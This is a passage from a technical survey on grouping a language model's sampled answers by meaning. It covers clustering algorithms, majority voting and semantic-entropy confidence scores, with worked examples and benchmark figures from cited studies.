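It is convenient to use one model both to answer questions and to group the answers by meaning. In their main experiments, Matta and colleagues had a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model answer 1,500 factual questions 16 times each and then group its own answers. They measured confidence in an answer as its cluster's share of the samples, excluding refusals and cut-off responses. This score had an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.559 when the model stated its confidence as a number and 0.596 when the score came from the probability of "True".

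Matta and colleagues then repeated the tests on nine other models, using the same judge on 200 questions per task. Because the judge never changed, the repeat can't rule out judge bias as the source of their results, although they argue that it does. If the judge tends to split or merge certain answers, that would affect all ten models. The repeat does test the judge on answers it didn't write, and the six other models with a reported AUROC scored between 0.558 and 0.737. These lower scores might suggest that self-judging inflated the main result, but the change in models and number of questions could also explain them.

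A model that gets a fact wrong can still match answers correctly. If it wrongly places Vienna on the Rhine, it can still tell "the Rhine" from "the Danube", because comparing the two answers doesn't require knowing which is right. The risk is in questions where deciding whether two answers match requires knowledge the model lacks. For example, a model that treats KRAS G12C and G12D as two names for one mutation may give both as answers and then put them in the same cluster, so the samples look unanimous even though they name different mutations.

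Using a different model as judge helps only if it doesn't make the same mistakes, and models trained on similar text may well make them. Fine-tuned variants of one model, such as the five adapters, are even less independent. Where answers contain codes, drug names or other near-identical terms, it is safer to have software compare those terms exactly and use the judge only for the surrounding wording.

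## Forming clusters from imperfect judgments

A judge that reads the whole list of answers returns clusters directly. Entailment tests and yes/no questions only produce a judgment for each pair of answers, so software has to build the clusters from those judgments. This is simple when the judgments are consistent with one another, but when they aren't, the choice of method affects the number of clusters and which one is largest.

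### The greedy pass

The usual method comes from Kuhn and colleagues. It is greedy in the sense that it places each answer once and never moves it:

1. The first answer opens the first cluster and becomes its representative.
2. The software takes the next answer and compares it with the representative of the oldest cluster, testing entailment in both directions.
3. If both verdicts are entailment, the answer joins that cluster and the software goes back to step 2 for the next answer.
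4. Otherwise, the software tries the representative of the next cluster.
5. An answer that matches no representative opens a new cluster and represents it from then on.

The published pseudocode omits the stopping rule in step 3, so anyone who copies it has to add the rule. Without it, the code opens a new cluster for every answer, including one that has just joined an existing cluster. Ten equivalent answers would produce ten overlapping clusters, with sizes from ten down to one. A comment beside the line that opens a cluster limits it to semantically distinct answers, so the omission looks like a mistake. *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms* (2025) reprints the pseudocode with the same omission. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) fixes it with a flag that records a match and a command that ends the search.

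Ten answers again take 9 comparisons if all of them match and 45 if none do, with two entailment calls each. In between, the cost depends on which clusters open first. If clusters open in the order 1, 2, …, k and end up with n₁, n₂, …, nₖ answers, a consistent judge makes

n₁ + 2n₂ + … + k·nₖ − k

comparisons. This is because an answer in the third cluster has to fail against two representatives before it matches the third, while the answer that opened the cluster only had to fail twice. For the river samples, the total is 13 comparisons if the Danube cluster opens first, the Rhine second and the Elbe third, and 21 in the reverse order. Skipping identical strings lowers both figures. Kuhn and colleagues consider the cost small because fewer than 20 samples are often enough, and even 20 answers that all differ take only 190 comparisons.

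### When the order of the answers matters

If sameness of meaning is transitive, a new answer can be compared with just one member of a cluster, because an answer that matches that member must match all the others. Kuhn and colleagues justify the shortcut this way, and *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* still defines sameness as transitive. Ideal sameness is transitive, but a judge's decisions may not be.

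Suppose a judge treats two dates as the same if one omits at most one detail that the other gives. "1998" matches "October 1998", and "October 1998" matches "1 October 1998", but "1998" does not match "1 October 1998" because it omits both the day and the month. (The loose entailment rule would match all three, since the full date entails the year, but a language model given a vague instruction could easily judge them this way.) With these judgments, the greedy pass gives three different results, depending on which answer comes first.

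| First answer | Clusters | Top-cluster share | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1998" | "1998" with "October 1998"; "1 October 1998" alone | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| "October 1998" | All three together | 1 | 0 |
| "1 October 1998" | "1 October 1998" with "October 1998"; "1998" alone | 0.67 | 0.64 |

The order can also decide a vote. For example, ten samples might contain two of "1998", one of "October 1998", two of "1 October 1998", four of "1999" and one of "2001". Five agree on the year 1998, but they form a single cluster only if "October 1998" comes before the other four, which happens in one in five random orders. Otherwise, the largest 1998 cluster has three members, and "1999" wins with four.

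Small differences in code can also change the clusters. In *Propaganda AI*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2025) use clustering to look for topics on which a model's answers are suspiciously uniform. Their software takes the first answer without a cluster, compares it with every later answer that has none, and then moves on to the next answer still without a cluster. This gives the same clusters as the greedy pass. They write that assignments never change, but their pseudocode doesn't check whether a later answer already has a cluster. If the order is "1998", "1 October 1998", "October 1998", the pseudocode first puts the third answer with "1998" and then moves it to "1 October 1998", so the larger cluster contains "1 October 1998" instead of "1998". With a transitive judge, the missing check only adds unnecessary calls, so a test on clear-cut answers would not reveal it.

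Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their judge sometimes accepts pairs that are not quite equivalent, so there may be no unique set of clusters and the result might depend on the order of comparisons. They say this "does not pose a noticeable problem" in practice, because the equivalences usually looked clear-cut when they inspected the output. They still list it as something for later algorithms to improve.

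Their view is plausible for trivia answers of a few words, which rarely differ in level of detail. But they base it on inspection and don't report how often a different order changed the clusters. Published measurements of this are hard to find, although the greedy pass remains in use. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), for example, applies it to steps in solutions to practical problems. Three people judged 55 pairs of steps to provide a standard for the entailment judge. This check measures the verdicts on pairs but can't detect order dependence, which only appears when the same answers are clustered in a different order.

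The effect of order is easy to measure on one's own data. Ten answers form 45 pairs, and once software has stored the judge's verdict on each pair, it can rerun the greedy pass in any number of orders without calling the judge again. It can also check the 120 triples for inconsistent ones, in which exactly two of the three pairs match. If there are none, the verdicts are transitive, so the order makes no difference and the greedy pass gives the same clusters as each of the methods below.

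### Connected components

Several methods reduce or remove the effect of answer order by using the judgments on all pairs. The simplest links every two answers that match and treats each connected group as a cluster. The three dates form one cluster in any order, because "October 1998" matches both of the others.

*Intent Factored Generation* (2025), which proposes a way to get more varied samples from a model, measures the variety with connected components because its language-model judge's decisions may not be transitive. *VISTA* (2026) tests every pair in both directions, then uses connected components to audit models that answer questions about images.

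Connected components are prone to false merges, since one wrong link is enough to join two clusters. Suppose ten answers form two groups of five with different meanings, and the judge wrongly matches 5% of the pairs that cross between the groups. There are 25 such pairs, so if the errors are independent, there is a 72% chance that at least one occurs and the two groups become one cluster. The greedy pass would misplace at least one answer 23% of the time, but it would almost never merge the two groups. Connected components are very tolerant of missed matches, however. If ten answers share one meaning and the judge misses 5% of the matches, the answers almost always stay connected, whereas the greedy pass keeps them together only 63% of the time.

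A loose judge makes chains more likely. *VISTA* prompts its judge to ignore differences in level of detail, so "1998" would probably match both "1 October 1998" and "3 November 1998". Connected components would then put the two full dates in the same cluster, even though they contradict each other. Connected components are safer with a strict judge, because chains can link equivalent answers that the judge failed to match directly.

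### Requiring every pair to match

The opposite policy, complete linkage, lets two clusters merge only if every answer in one matches every answer in the other. It never puts "1998" and "1 October 1998" together, so the three dates form two clusters. "October 1998" fits equally well with either neighbour, and software usually breaks the tie by the order of the list, so the result still depends on that order.

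This rule reduces false merges but increases false splits. Ten equivalent answers form 45 pairs, so a judge that independently misses 5% of matches will keep all ten together only about 10% of the time. Real misses tend to involve a few oddly worded answers, so the true figure is probably higher, but one such answer is still enough to split the group.

*Addressing Uncertainty in LLMs to Enhance Reliability in Generative AI* (2024) describes a less drastic method, which it contrasts with those that admit an answer to a cluster if it matches just one member. It adapts a statistical model called the distance-dependent Chinese restaurant process, in which customers arrive one at a time and either join earlier customers or start a new table. Here, similarity to earlier answers favours putting a new answer in their cluster, and a constant, α, sets how strongly the method favours starting a new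 one. The answers are still processed in sequence, so their order can affect the clusters.

### Average linkage and correlation clustering

Average linkage, which the section on embeddings used with cosine distances, also works with verdicts if a match counts as distance 0 and a mismatch as distance 1. Suppose "1998" and "October 1998" have merged, and "1 October 1998" matches only the second. Its mean distance to the pair is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, so a cutoff below 0.5 leaves two clusters and a higher one merges all three. The cutoff determines whether wrong splits or wrong merges are more common. With a cutoff of 0.5, two clusters merge roughly when most of the pairs between them match, so a few wrong verdicts have little effect once the clusters have several members.

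Correlation clustering looks for the partition that disagrees with the fewest pairwise judgments. A disagreement occurs when a pair judged to match is in different clusters, or a pair judged not to match is in the same cluster. The method doesn't require a cutoff or a preset number of clusters. *Tiered Clustering to Improve Lexical Entailment* (2014) uses a variant to group word senses and credits the method to a 2002 paper by Bansal and colleagues.

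For the three dates, putting everything in one cluster produces one disagreement, since "1998" and "1 October 1998" don't match. Putting either of those dates in its own cluster also produces one, and three separate clusters produce two. Under correlation clustering, three partitions therefore tie, and they are the same three that the greedy pass produces when it processes the dates in different orders.

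Repeated samples can break the tie, because software then counts disagreements over pairs of samples. The single cluster is at least as good as any other if "October 1998" is at least as common as each of the other two wordings. In the ten-sample example it occurred once and the others twice. Putting all five samples in one cluster would produce four disagreements, while either split would produce only two. Correlation clustering would therefore also make "1999" the winner, because it follows the verdicts even when they are a poor guide to the question.

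The exact calculation is feasible for small sets. Ten answers have 115,975 possible partitions, which a computer can check quickly, but 16 have about ten billion, and nobody knows an efficient exact method for large sets. Larger sets need an approximation, and the greedy pass is a reasonable one. Computer scientists have proved that when answers arrive in random order, as independent samples do, this pass produces on average at most three times as many disagreements as the best partition. This limit applies to the average over all orders, so a single run can do worse.

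### Choosing between them

The table sets out the methods for a judge that gives only yes-or-no verdicts.

| Method | Result for the three dates | Error it encourages | Comparisons for ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy pass | One or two clusters, depending on the order | False splits if a representative is oddly worded, false merges if it is vague | 9 to 45 |
| Connected components | One cluster | False merges | 9 to 45 |
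| Every pair must match | Two clusters, with a tie over which | False splits | 45 |
| Average linkage | One or two clusters, depending on the cutoff | Set by the cutoff | 45 |
| Correlation clustering | Three partitions tie | Neither in particular | 45 |

Connected components can finish in 9 comparisons when all the answers match, because software can skip any pair that a chain already joins. When there are several clusters, it needs many more comparisons than the greedy pass, since it has to test every pair across two clusters before keeping them apart. The river samples take 36 comparisons instead of 13.

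The extra comparisons add little waiting time, since software can send them all at once. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) has a language model score every pair in both orders and then applies spectral clustering. This method uses the scores to give each answer coordinates, so that closely linked answers lie near each other, and then sorts the answers into a chosen number of groups. But someone has to supply that number, and the number of distinct meanings is usually what people want to find out. *CSS* (2024) describes a way to get it with the same mathematics, by counting the zero eigenvalues of a matrix built from the links. That count equals the number of connected components, though, so a chain such as the three dates still counts as one meaning.

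Graded scores help more than a cleverer algorithm in cases like this. Suppose a yes/no judge gives "1998" and "October 1998" a score of 0.9, "October 1998" and "1 October 1998" 0.6, and "1998" and "1 October 1998" 0.2. With one minus the score as the distance, average linkage first merges "1998" and "October 1998", which are 0.1 apart. The full date is at a mean distance of 0.6 from that cluster, so a cutoff of 0.5 keeps it separate. Correlation clustering reaches the same partition if it weights each disagreement by how far the score is from 0.5. The total weight of the disagreements is 0.1 for this partition, 0.3 for a single cluster, and 0.4 for separating "1998" instead. Neither result depends on the order in which the answers are processed.

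A stable partition can still be wrong. If the question asked for the year, all three dates give the same answer and should form one cluster. The loose entailment rule gives the same pattern of verdicts for "1998" and two conflicting full dates, but putting those in one cluster would hide a contradiction. No method that uses only the verdicts can distinguish these cases, so when inconsistent triples are common, it is better to change the matching rule than the clustering method.

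Some answers fit more than one cluster, as "1998" does here. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) lists the restriction to a single cluster as a limitation of methods of this kind. Some confidence scores avoid this restriction by working directly with the similarities between answers. A program that needs a vote count can give half of the ambiguous answer's vote to each date, so each sample still counts as one vote.

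## Choosing an answer from the largest cluster

Once the samples are clustered, software can return the representative of the largest cluster as the answer. That cluster needs only a plurality of the samples, meaning more than any other cluster has.

The largest cluster doesn't need to hold a majority of the samples when the wrong answers are spread across many clusters. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.3 and each of seven wrong answers with probability 0.1. Among 100 samples, about 30 give the right answer and about 10 give each wrong one, so the largest cluster is right more than 99% of the time, compared with 30% for a single sample. A rule that required one cluster to hold over half of the samples would almost never return an answer.

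Voting lowers accuracy when wrong answers coincide. If the right answer has probability 0.3 but one wrong answer has 0.4, the right cluster wins only about 11% of the time with 100 samples, while a single sample is right 30% of the time.

### Counting votes or weighting them

Plain counting gives each sample one vote. A program can also weight each sample by a confidence score and add up the weights in each cluster. The obvious weight is the probability that the model gave to the text, but random sampling already favours probable texts, so this weighting favours them twice. This can bring back the problem that clustering solved, where a meaning with one common wording beats a more probable meaning spread over many wordings.

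If the proportions in the river example are the model's true probabilities, "the Rhine" has probability 0.4 and the three Danube wordings have 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The four Rhine samples add up to 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 and the five Danube samples to only 0.9, so the Rhine again has the higher total. Adding the probability of each distinct wording once avoids counting repeated samples more than once, and the Danube then has the higher total, 0.5 to 0.4.

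Weights make more sense when the answers are not random samples. *GCoT-Decoding* searches for answers systematically and has no use for a plain count:

1. Software starts ten answers from different first tokens, which it takes from the model's ranking at positions 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on along the Fibonacci sequence. It continues each one with the most probable token at every step.
2. If the probability of a token dips below 0.2 along the way, the software goes back to just before the first dip and tries two alternatives.
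3. The model completes the phrase "So the answer is:" to give a short answer.
4. The confidence is the average gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens in the short answer, scaled so that longer reasoning counts for more.
5. A greedy pass over embeddings, with a cosine cutoff of 0.8, forms the clusters. The software returns the first member of the cluster with the highest total confidence.

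In one of its examples, the question is what the Austro-Italian War, the Jacobite Rebellion and the Franco-Spanish War have in common. Three of the five answers were variants of "diplomatic initiatives", with confidences of 0.22, 0.18 and 0.09. The other two were "international treaty formation", with 0.14, and "historical wars", with 0.81. "Diplomatic initiatives" has the most votes, but "historical wars", the correct answer, has the highest total confidence, at 0.81 to 0.49.

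Clustering helped in this system. With Google's Gemma 7B, returning the most confident answer scored 15.3% on GSM8K, and clustering raised this to 21.8%. On SQuAD, a set of questions about supplied passages, the share of answers containing the reference text rose from 41.9% to 54.6%. Having a language model combine the answers did slightly better, at 22.1% and 55.8%, but added 8.3 seconds per question, compared with 0.2 for clustering. None of these comparisons includes a method that counts each answer equally, so they don't show whether the weights improve on a simple count.

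Other evidence on weighting is indirect. Lee, Hong and colleagues chose one of five responses by confidence alone, without clusters (*Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples*, 2025). On seven benchmarks, the best earlier confidence score raised average accuracy from 43.4% to 50.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 68.4% to 69.6% for GPT-4o. Confidence therefore helps somewhat in identifying correct answers, but they warn that a model's probabilities can be unreliable in unfamiliar subjects. With weighting, one high-confidence wrong answer could then outweigh several low-confidence correct ones.

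*Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) trains models to answer alike in different languages, using the plurality answer as the target. It compares plurality with five variants, including a strict majority and confidence weighting, on three models and two answer formats. Only two of the 30 differences were clearly different from zero, and both favoured plurality. The study measured agreement between languages, not accuracy, so it provides little evidence about which rule finds more right answers.

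Counting is the safer default for random samples. Its main weakness is ties, which are common in small sets. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, four samples split evenly 37.5% of the time and ten samples about 25% of the time. An odd number of samples prevents ties only when there are just two clusters. Ahmed and Elafifi break ties by choosing the cluster with the lower number. This is simple and repeatable but no better than a random choice. Total confidence is a more informative tiebreaker, and a few extra samples may also break the tie. If every sample is in its own cluster, all the clusters tie, and voting is no better than returning one sample.

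### Which member to return

The simplest method is to return the first member of the cluster. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) instead returns the most frequent response in each cluster. This works for short answers, but long responses rarely repeat word for word. Other systems return the most confident member or the one closest to the centre.

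"Closest to the centre" has two common definitions. Ontalvilla and colleagues return the member nearest the centroid, while Ahmed and Elafifi return the medoid, the member with the highest average similarity to the rest. With cosine similarity and embeddings of length one, both rules pick the same member, because an answer's similarities to all the members sum to its dot product with the sum of their embeddings, which points in the same direction as the centroid.

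With the toy embeddings from earlier sections, the representative of the five Danube samples is "It is the Danube", which only one sample used. Its embedding lies between those of the other two wordings. Any of the three would do here, because they give the same information. But the choice matters if a cluster contains both "1998" and "1 October 1998", because it determines whether the user sees the full date.

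The choice also matters when a cluster contains wrong answers. *GCoT-Decoding* reports SQuAD scores for different clustering algorithms and different representatives. Four algorithms gave scores within 0.3 points of one another, but the representative made a difference of six to seven points:

| Representative | Gemma 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| First member | 54.6% | 67.2% |
| Most confident member | 48.2% | 60.9% |
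| Member at the centre | 47.8% | 60.4% |

If all the members of a cluster were equally good answers, it wouldn't matter which one was chosen. Either the clusters mixed different answers, or some members worded the right answer in a way that failed the check for the reference text. The first member probably did best because the answers are ordered by the probability of their first tokens. Random samples have no such order, so the result doesn't carry over to them.

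For maths problems, Ahmed and Elafifi hold a second vote inside the largest cluster and return its most frequent final answer. This guards against embeddings that put different numbers close together. If a cluster contains twenty samples with the answer 12 and five with the answer 15, the second vote returns 12.

### Separating the clustering from the representative

Choosing the largest cluster and choosing its most central member are separate steps, and either could cause an improvement. Ahmed and Elafifi tested this with a method they call Semantic Cluster Voting, which embeds the samples, clusters them with average linkage and returns a representative.

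Their software sets the distance cutoff separately for each question, at the midpoint of the largest gap between successive merge distances. For "the Danube", "Danube River" and "the Rhine", the two Danube answers merge at a distance of 0.2 and the Rhine would join them at 0.7, so the cutoff is 0.45 and the Rhine stays separate.

The experiment used up to 64 samples for each of 250 prompts: 120 open-ended requests, 80 questions with long prose answers and 50 competition maths problems. The main model was Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B, and GPT-4o-mini scored the prose from 1 to 10. The baselines were the first sample and universal self-consistency, in which the model itself picks a response.

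An appendix compares the method with the same procedure without clusters, which returns the medoid of all the samples for prose and takes a majority vote over the final answers for maths. Both versions scored 74% on maths, compared with 64% for a single sample. Both scored 6.44 on the long-answer questions, and they scored 7.91 and 7.93 on open-ended prompts.

So the clustering step added nothing. On maths, the final answers were numbers that exact matching could already count. On open-ended prompts, nearly all the samples fell into one cluster, so its medoid was almost the same as the medoid of the whole set. Clustering can help only when samples form several groups that exact matching can't identify. Ontalvilla and colleagues' maths test with Qwen, which embedded whole solutions, was closer to that case, and clustering beat the overall centre by more than four points.

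### Finding the majority without forming clusters

A program can also look for the answer with the most support directly. The simplest way is to return the answer with the highest average similarity to the others, but this can choose one that belongs to no cluster.

Suppose ten responses consist of a group of five, a group of four and one vague response. Similarity is 0.9 within each group and 0.1 between the groups, and the vague response has a similarity of 0.55 to every other response. The average similarity to the other responses is 0.55 for the vague response and 0.51 for a member of the larger group, so choosing the response with the highest average would select the vague one.

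Latent Self-Consistency, the method from Oh and Lee, reduces this problem by giving high similarities extra weight. It scores response i as

wᵢ = (1/(N − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ exp(Sᵢⱼ/0.5)

where N is the number of responses and Sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between responses i and j. In the example, the members of the larger group now score 3.57 and the vague response 3.00. An optional step called Dynamic Top-K first estimates the size of the majority. It tracks how the best average similarity to the K nearest responses falls as K grows, stops just before the steepest drop, and ignores all responses beyond that point.

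The embeddings come from the answering model itself. The software adds six special "summary tokens" after each response and averages the model's internal representations at those positions. Oh and Lee trained only these tokens, using responses grouped by final answer, so that responses in the same group have similar embeddings. This added at most 0.9% to the time needed to generate the responses, compared with 7% to 18% for universal self-consistency.

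The training helps most on maths. With Llama 3.1 8B on the MATH benchmark, a single response scored 39.4%. The same selection rule scored 43.9% with an off-the-shelf sentence encoder and 52.6% with the trained summary tokens. Exact-match voting scored 52.5%, but it requires extracting the answer from each response, which the summary tokens do not.

Oh and Lee tested three models on six short-answer and five long-answer tasks, with ten responses per question. On the short-answer tasks, their method and exact matching averaged within one point of each other for every model. Results were mixed on TriviaQA, where free-text answers should favour matching by meaning. With Dynamic Top-K, their method scored 75.7% against 72.7% for exact matching on Llama 3.1 8B, but 53.2% against 56.1% on Qwen3 8B, and the two were level on Llama 3.3 70B.

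They also measured how often each method returned a response from the true largest group. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average over seven tasks was 93% for their method, 79% for universal self-consistency and 75% for a random response. They used GPT-4.1 to identify the largest group for the long answers, so those figures depend on which answers it classed as equivalent.

Finding the majority more reliably didn't always produce better answers. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, Llama 3.3 70B gave a true answer 50.6% of the time with universal self-consistency and 48.8% with Oh and Lee's basic method, even though universal self-consistency returned a majority response less often (86.5% of the time, compared with 94.1%). Oh and Lee suggest that universal self-consistency did better partly because the model reasons about which response is better, which can lead it to prefer a correct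 minority answer.

### Where voting beats a single response

The table gives results from the three systems, as percentages unless otherwise noted. The results for Oh and Lee include Dynamic Top-K, and the single response for *GCoT-Decoding* is generated by always choosing the most probable token.

| Task | System | Model | One response | Selected response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths, 200 problems | Ahmed and Elafifi, 32 samples | Qwen2.5 3B | 59.0 | 67.5 |
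| Trivia (TriviaQA) | Oh and Lee | Llama 3.1 8B | 62.4 | 75.7 |
| Questions on a passage (SQuAD) | *GCoT-Decoding* | Llama 3.1 8B | 60.6 | 67.2 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to (BARQA) | *GCoT-Decoding* | Qwen2.5 14B | 44.4 | 38.9 |
| Code (HumanEval) | Oh and Lee | Llama 3.1 8B | 54.5 | 58.5 |
| Code with more tests (HumanEval+) | Oh and Lee | Llama 3.3 70B | 76.8 | 75.6 |
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Oh and Lee | Llama 3.1 8B | 39.9 | 44.4 |
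| News summaries (ROUGE-1 × 100) | Oh and Lee | Llama 3.1 8B | 30.9 | 31.7 |
| Open-ended prompts (score out of 10) | Ahmed and Elafifi, 64 samples | Qwen2.5 3B | 7.69 | 7.93 |

Choosing an answer from the largest cluster helps most on questions with a short, checkable answer that the model sometimes gets right. It helps less on code and truthfulness, and stronger models gain less from it. On summaries and open-ended prompts, it barely helps. Ahmed and Elafifi found no measurable difference on questions with long prose answers, regardless of the number of samples.

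Voting can also do worse than a single response. On BARQA, *GCoT-Decoding* lowered Qwen2.5 14B's score by 5.5 points, although it helped the other two models. On HumanEval+, Oh and Lee's method scored slightly lower than one response from the 70B model.

*GCoT-Decoding* starts from low scores because it aims to draw out reasoning without prompting for it. Llama 3.1 8B scored 17.9% on GSM8K with a single response and 41.7% with the full method. Oh and Lee got 83.2% from a single response by the instruction-tuned version of that model, using prompts with worked examples. Instruction tuning and a good prompt together therefore improved accuracy far more than the aggregation did. On arithmetic, *GCoT-Decoding* also did worse for two of the three models than the earlier method it extends, which adds up confidence over exactly matching answers.

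In Ahmed and Elafifi's smaller maths test, three models' scores rose by 10 to 29 points. But the results table gives each method's best score across several sample sizes, which favours methods whose scores fluctuate. The 200-problem test is more reliable because the gain was clear at every sample size from four upwards.

*ModeX* (2026) links responses by the word sequences they share, splits the resulting graph into clusters and returns the central response of the dominant cluster. It claims consistent gains over single responses on summaries, code and maths. This is compatible with the small gains on open-ended prompts, because these tasks, unlike open-ended prompts, have reference answers or tests to check against.

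### Voting across models

When one model keeps repeating a mistake, more samples from it won't help, but samples from another model might. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* pools answers from several models into one set of clusters and returns an answer from the largest. The study drew 40 responses per question, split equally among the models in a team. It used 15 models with 6 to 141 billion parameters and 11 sets of reasoning and knowledge questions.

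The fairest baseline draws all 40 responses from the best single model in the team. Pooling was more accurate than this baseline for 92% of 586 teams of strong, evenly matched models, but the average relative gain was only 1.3%, enough to raise a score of 75% to about 76%. The gain over the median model in the team was 3.7%, which is the more realistic comparison if nobody knows in advance which model suits the questions. Pooling can also cost less, because some of the responses come from cheaper models.

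Teams of evenly matched models gained most reliably. Strong teams also gained more reliably than weak ones, even though they had better baselines to beat. The study suggests that strong models make more plausible guesses, so each tends to repeat its own mistakes, and adding another model helps because its mistakes differ. But it also cites work suggesting that strong models increasingly fail in similar ways, which would reduce the benefit.

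*The One-Word Census* (2026) reports that when 105 models from more than twenty labs were asked to name a tree, 95% of the answers were "oak". Models from different labs can therefore have the same default answer, so ten models may provide far fewer than ten independent opinions. This doesn't show that models share factual errors, since "oak" is a correct answer.

A pooled vote can also choose a wrong answer when one model consistently gives the right one. If each model gives eight responses, and an expert model is right every time but two others always give the same wrong answer, the wrong answer wins by 16 to 8. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* proposes weighting models by their known strengths or by their confidence but leaves this to future work. Raw probabilities would make poor weights because equally accurate models can differ in confidence.

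Pooling free-text answers from different models, which the study did not try, adds another risk. Models phrase answers differently, so a judge that is sensitive to style could group responses by the model that wrote them. The largest cluster would then be weak evidence of which answer is right. Comparing each response's cluster with the model that wrote it can help detect this.

### When the most common answer is the blandest

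For long, open-ended answers, the most common meaning may be the least interesting, because samples tend to share general remarks but differ in their specific ideas. A loose matching rule can add to this effect by grouping vague answers with specific ones.

Creative writing gives the clearest reason for concern. *Seeing the Hivemind* (2026) describes a tool for making outputs less alike, which finds phrases that occur in at least two samples and penalises them when the model writes again. The ideas that samples share are clichés, such as an "AI uprising" in science fiction, and returning the largest cluster would favour them. The paper reports that the tool reduced shared phrases, but this doesn't show that readers preferred the results.

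On Ahmed and Elafifi's open-ended prompts, which included brainstorming and creative writing, the selected answer never scored below a single sample on average. With 64 samples, it scored 0.24 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.44). But GPT-4o-mini scored the answers on overall quality, not originality, and the samples were so alike that the method had little chance to discard anything unusual.

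They attribute this likeness to instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. The median top-cluster share was 0.97 for the tuned Qwen model and 0.38 for the version before tuning, but the size of this gap is doubtful. The figures are supposed to come from eight samples per prompt, yet shares of eight samples are multiples of one eighth and cannot have a median of 0.97. That figure probably comes from 64 samples. In a separate test on 40 prompts, with eight samples for each model, the shares were 1.00 for the tuned model and 0.75 for the untuned one, so the tuned model was still less varied, but by a smaller margin.

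Making the samples more varied didn't help either. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 lowered the score of a single response by 0.81 points, and voting recovered only 0.17. Voting over samples from the untuned model raised its score from 5.53 to 6.20, still well below the tuned model's 7.75 for a single response.

The objection therefore remains largely untested. A test would need varied, good samples and people to rate them for originality as well as quality. Ahmed and Elafifi themselves warn that, on questions where reasonable people differ, returning the largest cluster discards minority views without telling the user. For such questions, it is better to show a representative answer from each sizeable cluster, along with the cluster's share of the samples.

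## Reading confidence from cluster sizes

The share of samples in an answer's cluster is one of several confidence scores based on cluster sizes. All of them rely on a model's answers varying more when it doesn't know the right one. The ten river samples, in clusters of five, four and one, can illustrate each score.

### Four scores for the river question

Let n be the number of samples, k the number of clusters and nᵢ the number of samples in cluster i. Three of the scores use only these counts. The fourth uses Pᵢ, the total probability the model gave to the distinct texts in cluster i, divided by the total for all clusters.

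| Score | Formula | Samples grouped by meaning | Samples grouped by exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-cluster share | max nᵢ / n | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Number of clusters | k | 3 | 5 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | −Σ (nᵢ/n) ln(nᵢ/n) | 0.943 | 1.471 |
| Likelihood-weighted semantic entropy | −Σ Pᵢ ln Pᵢ | 0.943 | 1.471 |

The entropies are in nats because they use natural logarithms. The discrete entropy is 0.5 × 0.693 + 0.4 × 0.916 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.943. The maximum for ten samples is ln 10, or 2.303, when they all differ in meaning. Exact matching adds about 0.53 because it treats the three ways of writing "the Danube" as different answers. The weighted entropy equals the discrete entropy here only because the example uses the sample proportions as the model's true probabilities.

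The weighted version is easy to get wrong. McCabe and colleagues write its sum over the sampled responses, which, taken literally, counts a repeated text every time it occurs. The Rhine would then outweigh the Danube, as it does in a vote weighted by probability, and the entropy would drop to 0.79. Farquhar and colleagues also replace each text's probability with an average per token, so that answers don't get low weights just for being long. If every word is one token, the weight of "It is the Danube" rises from 0.1 to 0.56 and that of "the Rhine" from 0.4 to 0.63. The Danube's share rises from 0.5 to 0.61 because it has three wordings. The five weights add up to 2.4, so the formula rescales them to total one.

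*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) argues that rescaling cluster probabilities to sum to 1 can make a cluster look confident when the samples cover very little of the model's probability. If the sampled texts in two clusters have total probabilities of 0.009 and 0.001, rescaling turns these into 0.9 and 0.1, although 99% of the model's probability lies on texts that nobody sampled. But a long answer with thousands of possible wordings also has a tiny sampled probability, even if the model puts nearly all its probability on one meaning. The raw totals are therefore informative mainly for short answers.

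Counting the answers in each cluster is a better default than using their token probabilities. It works without access to those probabilities, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it detects wrong answers about as well. McCabe and colleagues found that the two methods give nearly identical cluster shares on average, although the probabilities help when a small sample happens to contain too many copies of a rare answer.

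The first table in Kuhn and colleagues lists answers with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the same as the river clusters, but gives an entropy of 0.31 instead of 0.943. The lower figure is 0.943 divided by three, the number of clusters. The estimator in their text also divides by the number of clusters, but it adds up −ln p without weighting each term by p, so it would give 1.304. It would be correct if the average ran over the ten samples instead of the three clusters. Dividing by the number of clusters can give more varied answers a lower entropy. Ten different answers would score 2.303/10 = 0.23, less than the 0.35 for an even split between two answers. The 2024 paper by Farquhar and colleagues uses the weighted estimator in the table above, which has no such division.

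Top-cluster share and entropy can also rank questions differently. If ten samples split 5–5 for one question and 5–1–1–1–1–1 for another, the top share is 0.5 for both, but the entropy is 0.69 for the first and 1.50 for the second. By entropy, the second question is much less certain, although its plurality answer is more likely to be right because no other answer has more than one sample. The gap between the two largest shares, 0 for the first question and 0.4 for the second, captures this better. The gap is a plausible extra signal, but Kuhn and colleagues found that a related margin between answer probabilities predicted accuracy poorly.

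*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) prefers the share because it avoids explicit clustering. This saves computation if the program has already chosen an answer, since the program then compares each sample only with that answer. If the program still has to find the largest cluster, it needs the clusters anyway.

### How well entropy flags wrong answers

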